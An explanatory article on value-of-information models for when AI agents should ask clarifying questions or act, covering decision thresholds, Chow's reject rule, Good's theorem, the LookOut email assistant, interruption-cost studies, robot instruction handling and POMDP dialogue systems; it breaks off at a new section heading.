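# When an AI agent should ask and when it should proceed: value-of-information models and how agents behave

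## Asking as a decision with costs on both sides

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as booking travel, editing files, or writing and running code. Users rarely spell out everything the agent needs to know, so many requests have more than one reasonable reading. The agent can then act on the most likely reading or interrupt the user with a question. A wrong guess can waste an afternoon or destroy something, while too many needless questions leave the user doing the agent's work. The problem is older than language models. In 1999, an email assistant called LookOut had to choose between waiting, asking and acting. Much of the research on the problem rests on an idea from decision theory, that an agent should ask when the loss an answer would prevent, on average, is greater than the loss from asking.

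Suppose a user tells an agent to delete "the old draft". The folder holds two files that fit the description, and from their names and dates the agent is 90% sure which one the user means. Whether it should delete that file without asking depends on how much damage a wrong deletion would do and how much a question would bother the user. A value-of-information model combines these two factors with the 90% in one calculation.

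### The pieces of the sum

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define the pieces for agents built on language models. What the user wants is the *intent*, θ, which the agent cannot observe. The agent has only a *belief* b(θ), a probability for each possible intent: here 0.9 for one file and 0.1 for the other. Every action a has some utility U(θ, a) under each intent, and the *expected utility* of the action is the average of these, weighted by the belief:

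EU(a) = Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summing over the intents θ.

An agent that has to act now does best by taking the action with the highest expected utility. Call that highest value V(b). If the agent first puts a question q to the user, each possible answer y would shift its belief to some new belief bʸ, and it would then choose whatever action is best under bʸ. The *value of information* (VoI) of the question is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

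VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(bʸ) − V(b), summing over the answers y,

where p(y) is the probability the agent gives to hearing y. The *cost of asking*, c, is not in this formula. It covers the user's time, effort and delay, and the agent subtracts it afterwards: a question is worth putting only if its VoI is greater than c. (The subtraction makes sense only if both are in the same units, which is why the file example below runs in minutes of the user's time.)

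The concept of value of information predates work on AI agents. Dong and colleagues credit it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and to Ronald Howard (1966). In statistical decision theory, it was used to judge whether an experiment was worth running before making a decision. An agent can use it in the same way to judge whether a clarifying question is worth asking the user before it acts.

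The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the VoI of an answer that removes all uncertainty. No real question about the same decision can be worth more, so an agent whose cost of asking is above the EVPI can stop looking for a good question. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same quantity from regret. For each intent, regret is the gap in utility between the best action for that intent and the action the agent would actually take. The average of that gap under the agent's belief is the *expected regret*. It equals the EVPI when the agent would take the best action available now, because the first term then averages to what a fully informed agent would expect to get and the second averages to V(b). EVPI describes the value of an answer, but an agent can calculate expected regret from its own best guess, with no particular question in mind.

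### The threshold

Let deleting the right file cost nothing and deleting the wrong one cost L. That loss is the *stakes*. If the agent's best guess is right with probability p, acting now has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. The user knows which file they meant, so a clear answer brings the loss down to zero, and the EVPI is the whole of (1 − p)L. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

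The right-hand side is the *threshold*: below it the agent asks, above it the agent acts.

Suppose the user needs half a minute to read the question and reply, so c = 0.5. If the computer keeps deleted files and the user can restore one in two minutes, L = 2. The expected loss from acting is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 minutes, which is less than the half minute the question takes, so the agent should delete the file without asking. If deletion is permanent and the lost draft would take ten hours to rewrite, L = 600. The agent is as unsure as before, but the expected loss is now 60 minutes, so it should ask. It should delete without asking only if it is more than 99.9% sure.

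| Stakes L (minutes) | Expected loss at p = 0.9 | Threshold 1 − c/L | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.75 | act |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | either |
| 60 | 6 | 0.992 | ask |
| 600 | 60 | 0.999 | ask |

This is a problem with the common design in which an agent asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed cutoff. With a 95% cutoff, the agent will interrupt the user about a file that anyone could restore in two minutes. But if it is 96% sure, it will permanently delete ten hours of work without asking, even though the expected loss is 24 minutes and a question would take half a minute. Moving the cutoff reduces mistakes on one kind of task but increases them on the other.

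The tidy formula does assume that all mistakes cost the same and that guessing and asking are the only options. Drop either assumption and the sum still works, though the results can look odd. Let the likelier file be irreplaceable and the other one easy to restore. Deleting the likelier file has an expected loss of 0.1 × 600 = 60 minutes; deleting the less likely one, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The best action available now is then to delete the file the user probably did *not* mean, and the value of a perfect answer is 1.8 minutes instead of 60. (The agent should still ask, at half a minute.)

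In a more practical case, the agent can move its best guess to a holding folder instead of erasing it. Suppose the user later needs 0.2 minutes to empty the folder, or two minutes to restore a wrongly moved file. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 minutes. That is less than the loss from asking, so the agent should move the file without asking, even though erasing the wrong file would do as much harm as before. When a reversible action has a small expected loss, no question can be worth more than that loss.

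### Chow's rule

Engineers in pattern recognition worked on a similar problem decades ago. A machine that reads characters or sorts images can either assign an item to a class or reject it, leaving it to someone else. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the best rule is to reject an item when the probability of its most likely class is below a cutoff set by how bad an error is relative to a rejection.

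*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's rule to language-model agents that answer questions from a hospital database. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and withholding the answer to an answerable question earns 0. An answer that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)λ points on average, which is at least zero when p ≥ λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for λ = 1, 4 and 9, respectively.

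This is the same rule as the file-deletion rule. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is L = 1 + λ. Withholding gives up the point that a right answer would have earned, so c = 1, and 1 − c/L becomes λ/(1 + λ). A refusal leaves the task undone, whereas a question takes a moment of the user's time and then the agent finishes the job. So for the same stakes, an agent that can ask should usually be quicker to hold back than one that can only refuse.

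Song and colleagues added a monitor, Sentinel, that estimates from an agent's transcript whether its answer is right. At the lowest stakes, the monitor raised the score of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, from +0.08 to +0.24. The accuracy of delivered answers rose from 54% to 69%, but the share of questions answered fell from 84% to 55%. At λ = 9, the agent alone scored −3.02, while the monitored system scored +0.03, which is what a system gets by refusing everything. The stakes-dependent threshold prevented heavily penalized errors, but at high stakes it did so by withholding almost every answer, and it cannot make the agent itself more accurate.

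### When the answer is imperfect

Users misread questions, mix up file names and reply "yes" to things they have not looked at. Let r be the probability that the agent picks the right action after the reply. Asking now leaves an expected loss of (1 − r)L and costs c on top, so the agent should ask when

(r − p)L > c, or p < r − c/L.

When r = 1, this is the earlier rule. If the user names the wrong file 5% of the time, an agent that follows the reply is right 95% of the time, up from 90%. The question is then worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 minutes for the restorable file and 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes for the permanent one. The decisions don't change. If the user is wrong 15% of the time, an agent that weighs the reply against what it knew before should still put about 61% on its original guess when the user names the unexpected file. It would delete the same file whatever the user said, so r is still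 0.9 and the question is worth nothing at any stakes. The value of r depends on both the agent and the user, but it never drops below p for an agent that weighs replies correctly, because the agent can always ignore the reply.

A formula of the same form appears in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), which considers a small model that can hand a task to a larger one. The larger model is right with probability q, and the handover has a cost γ. After finishing its own attempt, the small model should hand over the task if its chance of being right, p, is below q − γ/L. This threshold matches r − c/L, except that a handover completely replaces the small model's judgement, so q can be lower than p, in which case the small model should keep the task.

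Both rules calculate the value of a single question by assuming that the agent must act right after the reply, a simplification known as *one-step lookahead*. This can undervalue a question that is useful only together with a follow-up. That is one reason designers of spoken dialogue systems, whose speech recognisers made constant errors, turned to methods that plan several questions ahead.

### Why the probabilities have to be right

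All these thresholds compare a cost ratio with a probability that the agent supplies itself. They give the right decisions only if the agent has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. High stakes make this requirement strict. An agent that reports 99.95% confidence exceeds the 0.999 threshold and deletes the file. If agents reporting that figure are actually right 99% of the time, a gap nobody would notice in ordinary use, the expected loss is 6 minutes, twelve times the loss from asking.

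If the stated probability is off by δ, the agent chooses wrongly only when the threshold lies between the stated and the true value, and the extra expected loss is then at most δL. In the example, δ is 0.0095, so the extra loss is at most 5.7 minutes; the actual figure is 5.5. Shaikh proves a bound of this kind for the handover problem, where the model decides again at every step, and concludes that better calibration helps more than a more sophisticated decision rule. Song and colleagues recalibrate their monitor's estimates before comparing them with Chow's threshold. The problem has long been known in pattern recognition. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports better results from a separate threshold for each class.

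### Information that changes nothing

An agent could instead ignore utilities and ask whichever question would teach it the most. The usual measure is *information gain*, the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's belief, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. With probabilities of 90% and 10% on the two files, the agent's uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, and a clear answer removes all of it.

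Suppose the agent is also unsure what the user will write next, with eight equally likely topics that give no clue to which file is the old draft. Asking about the topic would remove 3 bits of uncertainty, more than six times as much as asking about the file, so an agent that maximises information gain would ask about the topic. But the VoI of that question is zero, because the agent would delete the same file whatever the answer, while the question about the file is worth up to 60 minutes. Similarly, when the user answers wrongly 15% of the time, the reply carries about 0.15 bits about which file is the old draft but still cannot change what the agent does.

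Information gain also stays the same when the stakes change. The question about the file removes 0.47 bits whether or not the user can restore a deleted file. This is Dong and colleagues' main objection to agents that ask based on entropy or confidence alone, because such agents cannot distinguish a casual game from a medical diagnosis.

Information gain is still often a sensible way to choose the next question when every wrong guess is equally bad and the agent has to identify the intent exactly, as in twenty questions. But it gives no reason to stop asking, because it doesn't measure a benefit that can be weighed against c.

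### Why a free answer cannot hurt an ideal agent

Every reason given so far for not asking concerns the cost of the question. An ideal agent has no other reason, because the VoI of a question that costs nothing is never negative. At worst, the answer is irrelevant. Philosophers call this result Good's theorem, after a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to Hosiasson's 1931 paper.

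Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, explain the proof with taxes. A government that may set a different tax regime in each state can do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country, because it could always choose the same regime everywhere. Answers correspond to states and actions to regimes. Let S(a, y) be what action a contributes to expected utility from the cases in which the answer is y. Then

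Σ [maxₐ S(a, y)] ≥ maxₐ [Σ S(a, y)], with both sums over y.

The left side describes an agent that asks and then picks the best action for each answer, while the right side describes an agent that commits to one action in advance. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, adds that for the gain to be strictly positive, the agent must give some probability to an answer after which its original choice would no longer be among the best.

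The guarantee holds on average, not in every case. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so staying in looks better. Then they learn, correctly, that it is not raining, which raises the average for going out to 10. They go out, but it is windy, so they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had without the information. Learning whether it was raining was still the better bet beforehand, because it raised the expected payoff from 8 to about 9.3.

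The theorem needs several conditions, and some of them are less certain to hold between an agent and a user than in a laboratory. "Free" has to mean no delay or lost opportunities as well as no charge, as Ahmed and Salow stress. Asking must not itself affect whether the available actions succeed. A question breaks this condition if it makes the user change their mind or alerts a rival bidder. The theorem's restriction to a single decision-maker matters here, because another party who reacts to what the agent has learnt can leave the agent worse off for knowing it.

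The agent must also update correctly, and the possible answers must be true and must not overlap. Pettigrew gives an example of overlapping answers. A handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, with equal probability. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, so at a probability of one third it is a bad bet. A listener who takes either reply at face value gives teal a probability of one half, which makes the bet look good. The listener therefore always takes a bet that they were right to refuse before asking. A listener who knew how the owner chose the words would avoid this mistake, because the owner says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre. An agent reading a user's reply should likewise model why the user would say it, as well as what the words literally rule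 out.

That repair is not always available. Ahmed and Salow describe a glance at an unmarked clock face with sixty positions, where the viewer can tell the hand's position only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, the viewer is left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is "odd". The same happens at every position, so the evidence always favours the wrong answer. Someone who can buy a bet on either answer for 60 cents, paying a dollar if it wins, does better not to look, because looking would lead them to buy the losing bet. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work this way, with viewers unable to tell exactly what they have learnt. Ahmed and Salow need only that the matter is not obvious, which seems fair. In any case, a clear answer to a multiple-choice question about files is much less ambiguous than a glance at such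 a clock.

The remaining conditions concern the agent's preferences and beliefs. The agent has to maximise expected utility, which many people do not. The Allais paradox involves a lottery with 100 tickets. People tend to prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble that pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on the rest. When the £1 million on tickets 1 to 89 is removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Anyone who learns that their ticket is 90 or above faces the same choice in both versions, so in one of them, learning this would lead these people to choose the option they had turned down. By their own standards, they should prefer not to learn it. Some decision theorists regard such preferences as rational, and the theorem fails in the theories they have built to allow them.

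*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result can also fail for agents whose beliefs are ranges instead of single numbers, under plausible existing rules for deciding with imprecise probabilities. The formula p < 1 − c/L may give such agents no decision. Suppose an agent puts the probability that its guess about the draft is right between 0.7 and 0.95, and restoring a file takes two minutes. The threshold of 0.75 falls inside that range, so the agent needs a further rule for choosing within it.

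## How the LookOut email assistant chose between waiting, asking and acting

An agent told to delete a file can assume that the user wants something done, but an email assistant can't, because most messages need no help from it. LookOut, a scheduling assistant from Microsoft Research, could therefore leave the user alone, an option the agent in the file example didn't have. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how LookOut chose between waiting, asking and acting.

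### What LookOut did with a message

LookOut ran on top of Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment because of it. Horvitz trained the classifier, a linear support vector machine, on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier kept learning during use, because LookOut stored a message as another relevant example if the user turned to the calendar soon after reading it.

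When the probability that the user wanted help was high, LookOut searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. If it couldn't determine the day, it showed the whole week. At medium probabilities it asked first, in one mode through an animated character that spoke and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't answer, the question disappeared after a time that depended on the probability. At low probabilities LookOut did nothing, but the user could still start it by clicking an icon.

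LookOut also had to decide when to offer help, since an offer is a nuisance while the user is still reading. Horvitz logged how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service by hand. The delay rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used a default version of this curve to time its offers, and it could fit a separate curve to an individual user's habits.

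### One threshold, then two

The intent here has only two values: the user has the goal of scheduling something (G) or does not (¬G). The belief is then a single number p, the probability of G. With only two options, acting (A) and not acting (¬A), there are four outcomes, each with its own utility, and the expected utilities are

acting: p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G)

waiting: p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G).

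Plotted against p, these are two straight lines. They cross at the threshold

p* = x / (x + y), where x = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) and y = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G).

Here x is the loss from an unwanted action and y is the gain from a wanted one. LookOut should act if the probability that the user wants the action is above p*, and wait if it is below.

Asking adds a third line, because a dialogue (D) also has one utility if the user has the goal and another if they don't. Horvitz gives no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative.

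| Option | Goal present | Goal absent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Wait | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.5p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2p |

Without the option to ask, p* is 0.5. At that point, acting and waiting are each worth 0.5, while asking is worth 0.7. The line for asking crosses the line for waiting at p = 0.15/0.7, or about 0.21, and the line for acting at p = 0.75. So LookOut should wait below 0.21, ask between 0.21 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. Asking would be a waste if LookOut were certain either way, but it is the best choice in the middle range because it never turns out very badly.

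The dialogue utilities already include a deduction for asking. If there were no deduction and the answer were perfectly reliable, LookOut would act when the goal is present, for a utility of 1, and wait when it is absent, for a utility of 0.75. In the table, the dialogue utilities are 0.8 and 0.6, so asking lowers utility by 0.2 when the goal is present and by 0.15 when it is absent. At p = 0.5, the answer's VoI is 0.375 and the average deduction is 0.175, so the expected utility of asking is 0.2 higher than that of acting or waiting.

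### When the user is busy

Horvitz points out that the utilities change with the situation. A calendar that pops up unasked is a bigger nuisance to someone concentrating on other work, and a smaller one on a large screen with room to spare. Someone in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear. The next table changes the example accordingly. (Utilities can fall below zero, since only the differences between them matter.)

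| Change from the first example | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Unwanted action is worse by 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Any question is worse by 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Both of these | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Any question is worse by 0.2 | never asks | 0.50 |
| Missing a wanted action is worse by 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

The effect of a user being busy therefore depends on what it makes worse. If it mainly makes unwanted actions worse, LookOut should ask more and act less. If it mainly makes questions worse, the range of probabilities in which LookOut asks shrinks from both ends, so it should sometimes act where it would otherwise have asked. With both changes at once, the probability needed for LookOut to act is slightly lower than for a relaxed user.

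LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace, or they could skip utilities and set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz doesn't report how accurate the classifier was or any trial of whether LookOut helped people, so the paper is more useful as a guide to setting up the decision than as evidence of how well LookOut made it.

### What an interruption costs

The example simply assumed a penalty for each question. Over the next eight years, Horvitz and several colleagues tried to measure how interruptions affect people at work. *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz, 2000) found that messages lengthened a task most when they arrived while people were evaluating results. People also took longer to deal with and recover from irrelevant messages than relevant ones. This suggests that clarifying questions are somewhat less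 disruptive when the user is still working on the task they concern.

In a follow-up study, *Notification, Disruption, and Memory* (Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz, 2001), 16 people each searched 64 lists of 80 book titles. Half the trials gave them an exact title to find, and the other half gave a short description of the book. In half of the trials, an instant message arrived with a multiplication or division problem that the participant had to solve before returning to the list. The messages slowed people down, and more so in the title searches, which were quicker. People who had been interrupted also needed more reminders of what they were looking for, especially if the message came early in the search. An agent that has to ask something may therefore disrupt the user less if it waits until they have settled into a new task.

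Seconds of delay are not yet in the same units as the value of an appointment. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, used money. They asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid a given interruption, such as a phone call or a visual alert, in each of several states. The expected cost of interruption is then the average of these amounts, weighted by the probability of each state:

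ECI = Σ p(state) × cost(state).

To estimate the probabilities, the researchers filmed two people at work for five hours each, in one-hour sessions, while software logged their computer activity, calendar, head position and nearby conversation. The two then watched the recordings and rated how disruptive an interruption would have been during each stretch, as low, medium or high. A model trained on each person's logs identified the right level 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other, while always guessing the most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the test cases were two-second slices drawn at random from the same sessions as the training data. Each model did worse than the simple guess when applied to the other person, with accuracies of 28% and 32%.

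*BusyBody*, a later system by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, replaced the video with an occasional pop-up question about whether the user was busy. After several weeks, the models for four colleagues predicted the answers with 70% to 87% accuracy, from between 470 and 2,365 training cases each. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often each person was busy. One participant set the cost of an interruption at a dollar when busy and nothing when free, so a 70% chance of being busy gave an expected cost of 70 cents. The participants found the pop-ups somewhat annoying, which is a real difficulty with this method because it has to interrupt people to learn the cost of interrupting them.

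Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, used such figures in the Notification Platform, which passed on a message only if its estimated value in dollars was greater than the cost of the disruption. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 people over two weeks and counted an average of 4.28 interruptions an hour from email alerts and 3.21 from instant messages.

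It is often best to wait a little before interrupting. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, analysed 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees and found that the average spell lasted 43 seconds. Each employee had defined "busy" by rules about open programs and conversation, so a spell could end just because someone switched windows. Suppose an interruption costs c while the user is busy and nothing afterwards, and busy spells end at a constant rate λ per second. Waiting then saves an average of λc per second, so it is worthwhile as long as the message loses value more slowly than that. With an average spell of 43 seconds and c at one dollar, the limit is about 2.3 cents a second. Few questions from an email assistant are that urgent, but the delay can cost more when an agent can't continue without an answer.

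### Robots that execute, ask or refuse

Language models now supply the probability that LookOut got from its classifier, but the choice can have the same form. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies it to robots that receive instructions in ordinary language. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks the object or ability it needs) or unsafe. The robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse it, and the operator sets a loss for each combination:

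| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY picks the action with the lowest expected loss. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, there are again two thresholds. The robot executes when the probability of "clear" is above 18/19, about 95%, refuses when it is below 40%, and asks in between. If the doubt is between clear and ambiguous, the robot executes when that probability is above 5/6 and otherwise asks. It never refuses, because asking has a lower loss than refusing whether the instruction is clear or ambiguous. When Derner doubles the losses from asking, the 5/6 threshold drops to 5/7, so the robot does more on its own, just as LookOut should when questions become more of a nuisance. A higher loss for unsafe execution makes the robot ask in cases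 where it would have executed, but does not make it refuse more.

To get the probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions combines the ratings with the ten votes. Derner then left the statistical model unchanged and tested CATWAY with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The test sets were 441 more household instructions, 181 instructions for a factory robot and a delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. All the tests used text and did not run any robots.

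| Mean loss per instruction | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Model told the loss table | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model simply asked to choose | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model. But it executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, against 92% for a model simply asked to choose, and it needed eleven model outputs per decision instead of one. It clearly outperformed a model that had seen the loss table on the household set, but on each of the other two sets its advantage was statistically significant in only two of the six model configurations. A simpler rule, which acts when the ten votes leave only one plausible condition, did about as well as CATWAY on those two sets. The results support including losses in the decision more firmly than they support CATWAY's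 way of estimating the probabilities.

### When a wrong probability does no harm

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, automatically tests changes to its code. A failed test may mean that the change broke something (a regression) or that the test fails now and then regardless of the change. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) uses this as one of its cases for "Bellman language models", in which a program computes an agent's recurring decisions in advance and calls the language model only for the rest. When rerunning the test is no longer worthwhile, the remaining options are to dismiss the failure, undo the change or escalate to a person. Dismissing the failure wastes two hours of developer time if it was a regression, undoing the change wastes one hour if it wasn't, and escalating takes a quarter of an hour either way.

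If b is the probability of a regression, the expected time lost is 2b hours for dismissing the failure, 1 − b hours for undoing the change and 0.25 hours for escalating. Dismissing is therefore best when b is below 0.125, undoing when b is above 0.75, and escalating in between. If the agent estimates b at 0.3 when it should be 0.5, it still correctly escalates. If it estimates 0.8 when b should be 0.7, it undoes a change it should have escalated, but the expected loss is only three minutes greater (0.3 hours instead of 0.25). A larger error can matter more. If the agent estimates 0.1 when b should be 0.5, it dismisses the failure and loses an expected hour, 45 minutes more than if it had escalated.

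Without the option to escalate, the agent would have to either dismiss the failure or undo the change, with a single threshold at one third. The estimate of 0.3 would then fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and the resulting choice would waste half an hour. An agent that can ask a person can therefore work with rougher probability estimates in the middle range than one that has to guess.

On Mozilla's data, the controller undid the change when it was most confident, and it was right in 51 of those 71 cases (72%), just short of the 75% needed. Calibration, which adjusted how much each piece of evidence counted, lowered the cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16. Running the test once more and then escalating cost less, at $13.23, but the difference was not significant.

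How accurately an agent must estimate a probability therefore depends on where its thresholds lie. In the first LookOut example, the assistant asks the same question whether its estimate is 0.3 or 0.7, but a CATWAY robot that suspects an unsafe instruction has to distinguish 94% from 96% because a threshold lies between them.

In one of Derner's tests, a small difference in estimated probability determined whether the robot asked or acted. One version of the system used only the ten votes and added a small constant to each count, so that a unanimous vote was not treated as certain. With the model Gemma 4 and no reasoning step, the constant fitted to the household data turned ten votes for "clear" into a probability of about 0.886. Under the loss table, the robot executes such an instruction only above about 0.893, so it asked about every one. All 42 of these unanimous votes on the new robots'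 instructions were correct, so none of the questions was needed, and the mean loss was 0.271. The next smaller constant that Derner considered would have given a probability of about 0.897 and a mean loss of 0.039. Both probabilities were roughly ten points below the votes' actual accuracy on those instructions, but only the first was below the threshold.

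## How spoken dialogue systems planned questions with unreliable answers

The LookOut calculation gave a dialogue a single utility, which assumes that one exchange with the user settles the matter. Telephone systems that book flights or read out bank balances can't assume this, because they often mishear the reply. In the commercial AT&T systems described in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010), the speech recogniser's best guess was right about 78% of the time when callers named a city and state, and 92% of the time when they answered a yes-or-no question. It almost never confused a plain "yes" with a plain "no", but callers also added remarks, talked to colleagues or said nothing.

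A single error could ruin a whole call. A caller to Communicator, a travel system from Carnegie Mellon University, gave their name, which the system recognized as "Athens in Akron". It asked whether they meant Athens in Georgia or in Greece. It didn't accept the answer "neither" and asked again. When the caller gave in and said "Georgia", the system began booking a flight from Athens.

Speech recognisers attach a confidence score to each guess, and most commercial systems followed a flow chart that accepted a guess above some cutoff and otherwise asked again. Any cutoff accepts some errors and rejects some correct guesses. These systems also used only the latest reply. If a caller said "Boston" twice and the recogniser got it right both times with low confidence, the system discarded both guesses, although together they were good evidence for Boston. From about 2000, several research groups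 therefore tried a model that updates a belief about what the caller wants after each reply and uses it to plan its questions.

### The parts of a POMDP

Earlier researchers had modelled dialogue as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent makes a series of choices and always knows the current state. *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) treated the user's intent as a state the agent can't see, which makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The table lists the parts of a POMDP, with values for a small problem adapted from Williams and Young (2007), in which a voicemail system has to find out whether the user wants to save or delete a message.

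| Part | Meaning | Voicemail problem |
|---|---|---|
| States s | What may be true, including the intent | The user wants to save, or to delete |
| Actions a | What the agent can do | Ask, save, delete |
| Transitions P(s′∣s, a) | How the state changes after an action | A question leaves the intent as it was |
| Observations P(o∣s′, a) | What the agent may hear, and how often | "Save" or "delete", right 80% of the time |
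| Rewards R(s, a) | The payoff of each action in each state | Question −1, correct action +5, wrongly saving −10, wrongly deleting −20 |
| Discount γ | The weight on later rewards | 1, so they count in full |
| Initial belief b | The probabilities at the start | Save 0.65, delete 0.35 |

In a working system the state also includes what the user really said last and which details the system has already confirmed.

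After taking action a and hearing o, the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = η P(o∣s′, a) Σ P(s′∣s, a) b(s), summing over the old states s.

The sum predicts the new state before the agent takes the reply into account. The factor in front of the sum gives more weight to states in which that reply was likely, and η rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the voicemail system asks and hears "delete". The weight on "delete" becomes 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, and the weight on "save" becomes 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. The probability of "delete" is then 0.28 divided by the total, 0.41, or 68%.

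A *policy* tells the agent what to do at each belief. A travel system might ask an open question when it has little idea of the destination, confirm ("Was that Boston?") when one city is ahead, and issue the ticket when it is nearly sure. Confirming gets a more reliable reply, as the AT&T figures suggest, but it can check only one guess at a time. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, which Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, write as

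V(b) = max over a of [R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o∣b, a) V(b′)], summing over the observations o.

Here R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward. V appears on both sides, so the value of a question includes the value of any questions that might follow it. One-step lookahead replaces the V on the right with the value of the best final action.

### One question or two

The next table shows the voicemail system's beliefs after various answers and the expected value of then saving or deleting the message, before subtracting the penalty for asking the questions.

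| Answers heard | Probability of "delete" | Saving is worth | Deleting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | −0.25 | −11.25 |
| "Save" | 0.12 | 3.22 | −17.03 |
| "Delete" | 0.68 | −5.24 | −2.93 |
| "Delete", then "save" | 0.35 | −0.25 | −11.25 |
| "Delete", then "delete" | 0.90 | −8.44 | 2.40 |

Without asking, the best action is to save, which is worth 0.65 × 5 − 0.35 × 10 = −0.25. If the system asks once and must then act, it hears "save" with probability 0.59 and saves, or hears "delete" with probability 0.41 and deletes. That is worth

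0.59 × 3.22 + 0.41 × (−2.93) − 1 = −0.30.

The question has a VoI of 0.95 and a cost of 1, so a system with one-step lookahead saves the message without asking. (The EVPI is 5.25, so a reliable answer would easily be worth the cost.)

The trouble with the one-question plan lies in what happens after "delete". At 68%, both actions have a negative expected value, and the system has to take one of them. Now let it ask a second time in that case only. The second answer is "delete" with probability 0.61 and "save" with probability 0.39, so asking again is worth

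0.61 × 2.40 + 0.39 × (−0.25) − 1 = 0.37,

instead of −2.93. The whole plan is then worth

0.59 × 3.22 + 0.41 × 0.37 − 1 = 1.05,

which is 1.30 more than saving at once. The system should ask. It will need 1.41 questions on average, and it will do what the user wants 85% of the time instead of 65%.

A system with one-step lookahead would ask the second question if it had already heard "delete", because by then a single question is clearly worth asking. But it ignores that option when it values the first question, so it starts asking only when the probability of "delete" reaches 35.3%, just above the problem's starting probability. With a second question available, it should start at 22%.

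If there is no limit on questions, the best plan is worth about 1.31. The system saves as soon as it has heard "save" one more time than "delete", but deletes only when it has heard "delete" three more times than "save", because a wrong deletion carries a heavy penalty.

These results assume that a second answer is as reliable as the first, but a recogniser that mishears someone's accent may make the same error twice. Even so, the two-question plan beats saving at once unless the second answer simply repeats the first about three-quarters of the time. The accuracy of the answers matters more. Above about 80%, a system using one-step lookahead would also ask. Below about 72%, even two questions aren't worth asking. The two methods lead to different first moves only between those figures, a range that includes AT&T's 78% for city names.

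### A robot in a nursing home

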